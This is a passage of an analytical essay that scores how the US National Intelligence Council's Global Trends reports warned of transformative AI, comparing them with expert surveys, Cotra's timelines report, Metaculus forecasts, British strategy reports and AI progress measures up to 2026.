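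The NIC expected AI to transform almost all industries by 2040, eliminating some kinds of job and creating others. The rest of the passage describes something milder than a revolution, in which people would commonly work alongside machines and countries would need to invest in education and retraining. The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" appears in the chapter's section on materials and manufacturing, as a name others use for the whole period of rapid change.

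In the chapter's last paragraph, on existential risks, the National Intelligence Council listed "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war, and called them all "low-probability, high-impact events". It thought governments could gain some resilience by identifying such risks and planning for them. It did not explain what runaway AI was or how it might come about.

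"Low-probability" gives some indication of likelihood, which the five scenarios do not. But it isn't a term on the official scale and could mean 1% or 15%, so an official who would prepare for a risk of 2.5% or more could not use it to decide whether to prepare. The NIC also applied the term only to AI that escapes control. It gave no likelihood for the possibility that AI could replace most office workers while doing exactly what its owners wanted.

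Elsewhere, the chapter gave numerical forecasts. It estimated that biotechnology might affect 20% of global economic activity by 2040, based on how fast the sector had been growing relative to the economy. It also repeated a projection that the number of connected devices would rise from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025. It suggested that other countries might become technological leaders in the 2030s, but it didn't name a decade for AGI. There was no growth rate for AGI, though there were growth rates for the computing power used in AI.

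The NIC was clearer in 2021 than in 2017 about what general AI would be, and less alarmed about it. The same norms applied to both editions, so they can't explain the difference. The 2017 edition warned fairly bluntly of danger while following those norms, and the 2021 edition could have done the same.

### How the three editions score

| Condition | 2012 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names transformative AI | No | Partly: job losses and existential risk, but not the scale of economic change | Partly: defines AGI and mentions runaway AI, but not a transformed society |
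| States a likelihood | No | Partly: "likely" to be dangerous, if unregulated | Partly: "low-probability", for runaway AI only |
| Gives a date or signs | No | No | No |
| Appears in time | Nothing to deliver | Probably | Probably |
| Reaches someone able to act | Nothing to deliver | Yes | Yes |

The "probably" in the fourth row depends on when transformative AI arrives. The 2021 edition came out 19 years ahead if it arrives in 2040, but seven years ahead if it arrives in 2028. Seven years is long enough to pass a law but perhaps not to redesign a tax system. The fifth row rests on the generous assumption that an official who received the report would have read as far as the last paragraph of the technology chapter.

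The reports most clearly failed to meet the third condition. Signs would have been easier to supply than dates, because an author can name them without knowing when anything will happen. The NIC could have helped readers in 2023 by writing, for example, that AGI would be closer than most people thought if one AI system learned to do many kinds of office work without separate training for each.

### What other forecasters expected

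Researchers were already asking AI specialists when advanced AI might arrive before the 2017 edition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They surveyed four groups, including people at two conferences and the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and received 170 replies. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

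*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017) reported a larger survey from 2016, with replies from 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading conferences. It used a stricter threshold, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent also gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely bad, for example human extinction.

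Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) how much computation it might take to train a transformative system, using the human brain as a rough guide. She then projected how quickly hardware would get cheaper, how quickly algorithms would improve, and how much companies would be willing to spend. Her forecast is the first year in which companies would be willing to pay for the required computation. Because that requirement is extremely uncertain, she used a wide range of values for it and got a spread of dates. Her method is a much more elaborate version of the NIC's biotechnology forecast, which extended a growth rate to 2040.

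Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will be developed. To count, a system must pass a set of tests that includes assembling a model car. The median forecast changed during 2021, so it allows only a rough comparison.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Odds or dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | AI can do most jobs as well as a typical person | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
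| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| Metaculus | 2021 | First general AI system | 50% by roughly mid-century |

None of these forecasters expected transformative AI to be more likely than not within the next 20 years. But their forecasts can be converted into the number an official would have wanted, the chance within the period that an edition covered. Suppose the probability rises in a straight line between the dates given. The chance by 2040, the horizon of the 2021 edition, is then:

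Grace and colleagues: 10% + (15/36) × 40% ≈ 27%

Cotra: 15% + (4/14) × 35% = 25%

The same calculation for Müller and Bostrom's survey gives about 39% by 2035, the horizon of the 2017 edition. The most-cited researchers in the survey put the 50% date later, at 2050, which works out to about 27% by 2035.

A straight line is crude, but there are stronger reasons to distrust these figures. People who think AGI is near may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and one of the conferences in the earlier survey was devoted to AGI. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every *job*. The 50% date was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for jobs.

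Even if a sceptic halved the 27%, it would still be more than 13%, about five times the 2.5% threshold. The NIC could have printed the figure with all these objections beside it. It would have done better to print the number than the official term, because 27% falls in the band that ODNI calls "unlikely", and many readers would have stopped reading when they saw that word.

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story starting in 2022. In 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In 2025 AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts, and by 2026 AI assistants are part of ordinary life. Much of this was close to what happened, but he predicted the Diplomacy result too late. A system from Meta was beating most players in an online league by late 2022.

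Kokotajlo's story is a scenario, mostly without probabilities, like those in Global Trends. It is more useful as a warning because it describes events in each year that a reader can look for. But it appeared five months after the 2021 edition, so the NIC could not have consulted it, and the story ends in 2026, before AI has transformed society. It is also only one person's forecast, and other people wrote confident stories about the 2020s that have since been forgotten.

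On the five-part test, Cotra and the surveys do well on the first four conditions, which the NIC mostly failed, but badly on the fifth. Cotra posted her draft on an internet forum, and nobody gave the surveys to an incoming President along with material for a national security strategy. In 2021, the NIC could have given its readers the outside forecasters' dates in one paragraph, without doing original research.

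### Governments outside the intelligence agencies

The obstacle might have been government itself rather than intelligence norms. Britain's Global Strategic Trends is one test of this, because it is not written by an intelligence agency. The Ministry of Defence has produced it for defence planners since 2001 through a military think tank.

The February 2010 edition, which looked ahead to 2040, predicted a period of transition and instability. Its main themes were climate change, population growth, scarce resources, a revival of ideology, a shift of power from West to East and the struggle to govern the world effectively. AI was not among them. The themes were similar to those of the American Global Trends series, whose edition published two years later had a similar omission.

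The British reports also resembled the NIC's in having little connection to their own government's policy. The historian Hew Strachan told the 2010 parliamentary inquiry *Who does UK National Strategy?* that the programme described what was likely to happen to the world but paid little attention to what Britain was trying to do. Peter Hennessy, another historian, told the inquiry that he admired the work but could see no sign of it in that year's defence review. So a report can leave out its own country's policy, and officials can ignore the report, even when no intelligence agency is involved.

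This comparison covers only one edition and its main findings, so it is weak evidence. Hardly anyone was writing about transformative AI in 2010, and that edition may draw on themes from earlier American ones. A later American report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is more relevant. It came from a White House committee on technology, three months before the 2017 edition of Global Trends. The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away.

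The committee wrote only about AI, was not bound by intelligence norms, and could and did recommend policies. It did a little better than the NIC on timing, because it said general AI was "at least decades" away, but its warning was worse because that estimate gave officials a reason to wait. The median researcher in 2016 also thought general AI was decades away, but gave it a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. The committee reported only the consensus and left out the chance of an earlier arrival, which might have justified preparing.

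### Progress by 2026

Several measures suggest that AI has moved faster than most of these forecasters expected. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about 270 times as long. METR considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so the true figure could be much higher.

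AI has improved even faster at mathematics. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was new in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected faulty problems in between.

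Neither measure shows that AI has transformed society, though. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings had stayed at 37%. During the industrial revolution, factories took decades to make full use of new machines. The same process may be much faster with AI, but test scores don't measure how much faster.

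Forecasters have responded to this progress by moving their dates earlier. Two years after her report, Cotra moved her 50% date from about 2050 to about 2040. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents gave a 50% date of 2047, 13 years earlier than in their survey a year before. By July 2026 the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was October 2032. Such large revisions over such short periods, all in the same direction, suggest that forecasters free of the NIC's norms also missed a lot.

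In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to be able to write a decent high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it at the end of 2022.

### Experts who still expect too little

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. Its experts state probabilities and dates, as Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the NIC to do. But the institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If the NIC had adopted the median expert's numbers, it would probably have underestimated progress too, though because the numbers were explicit, it could have noticed the error and corrected it in the next edition.

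The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is a reason not to declare the NIC wrong. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding: AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at:

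0.8 × 50% = 40%

If that person is right, there will most likely be no AGI in 2040, as in the NIC's five scenarios. Transformative AI could still come earlier, because AI might change society enormously while remaining worse than the best lawyers. The experts may also be underestimating progress again.

The NIC never said that transformative AI would not arrive by 2040, and as of December 2026 that year is more than 13 years away. An edition can therefore fail to warn of transformative AI without saying anything false about it. That transformative AI has not arrived does not show that an edition was right to leave out a warning, because a risk can merit a warning even if the event never happens.

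### How much each norm explains

There are two gaps between what the NIC published in 2021 and what forecasters thought in 2026. The first is between the NIC's "unclear" and the estimate of about 25% by 2040 that a reader could have derived from work already in print. The norms might explain this gap, since people who didn't follow them had gone beyond "unclear". The second is between that 25% and later, higher estimates, such as an even chance by 2032 on Metaculus. The norms can't explain this gap, because almost everyone in 2021 gave lower estimates than these. Its size is also disputed, since the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast implies that it is small.

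Not all of the first gap is due to the norms either. The NIC may have known about the surveys when it prepared the 2021 edition and found them unconvincing, or it may never have come across them. No AI developer was among the organisations that contributed research to the edition, though the NIC consulted unnamed "technology leaders" when choosing which technologies to cover.

| Norm | Parts of the test it weakens | What lifting it alone would have changed | Strength of the evidence |
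|---|---|---|---|
| Seek agreement | Naming, likelihood | Perhaps a minority view on AGI, if the NIC had found someone to write it | Weak: nobody has reported that reviewers cut such a passage |
| Leave American politics and policy alone | Signs | Perhaps a discussion of how US law might change the pace; little else before 2021 | Weak: the technology could be described without it |
| Give scenarios no probabilities | Likelihood, date | A figure of about 25% by 2040, with caveats | Strong that the figure was missing and available; moderate that the norm was the reason |
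| Treat states as the main actors | Naming, signs | A scenario in which AI changes society | Moderate: visible in the text, but no account of the drafting confirms it |

The evidence is weakest for the norm of seeking agreement. In 2017 the NIC published a disagreement among experts about the scale of technological change, and a blunt sentence about danger that some reviewers must have disliked. Seeking agreement may have kept bolder passages out of the drafts, but an author who expected transformative AI could apparently have published something about it.

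The norm about American affairs mattered less than it appears to have. The National Intelligence Council did not mention GPT-3 in the technology chapter of the 2021 edition, although OpenAI, an American company, had released it nine months earlier, in June 2020. A general preference for trends over examples is a more likely reason than reluctance to discuss American firms, because the chapter doesn't name any Chinese AI company either.

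The case against leaving out probabilities is the strongest, but that practice applied only to scenarios, and none of them included AGI. The 25% figure would have had to go in the technology chapter, which already gave numbers for biotechnology and connected devices, and no norm prevented including it there. The omission therefore seems to reflect, in part, a judgement that AGI was too uncertain to quantify. Cotra and the survey researchers also thought AGI was very uncertain, so they gave wide ranges.

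Putting states first probably did more damage, because it affected what the National Intelligence Council thought to ask. The 2021 chapter described technology as "a tool of national power" and discussed AI's effects on warfare, surveillance and competition with China in some detail. It defined AGI and labeled it on a chart, but did not analyze it. An editor who wanted a scenario about a transformed economy would have needed a date for it, and so would have had a reason to look for the surveys.
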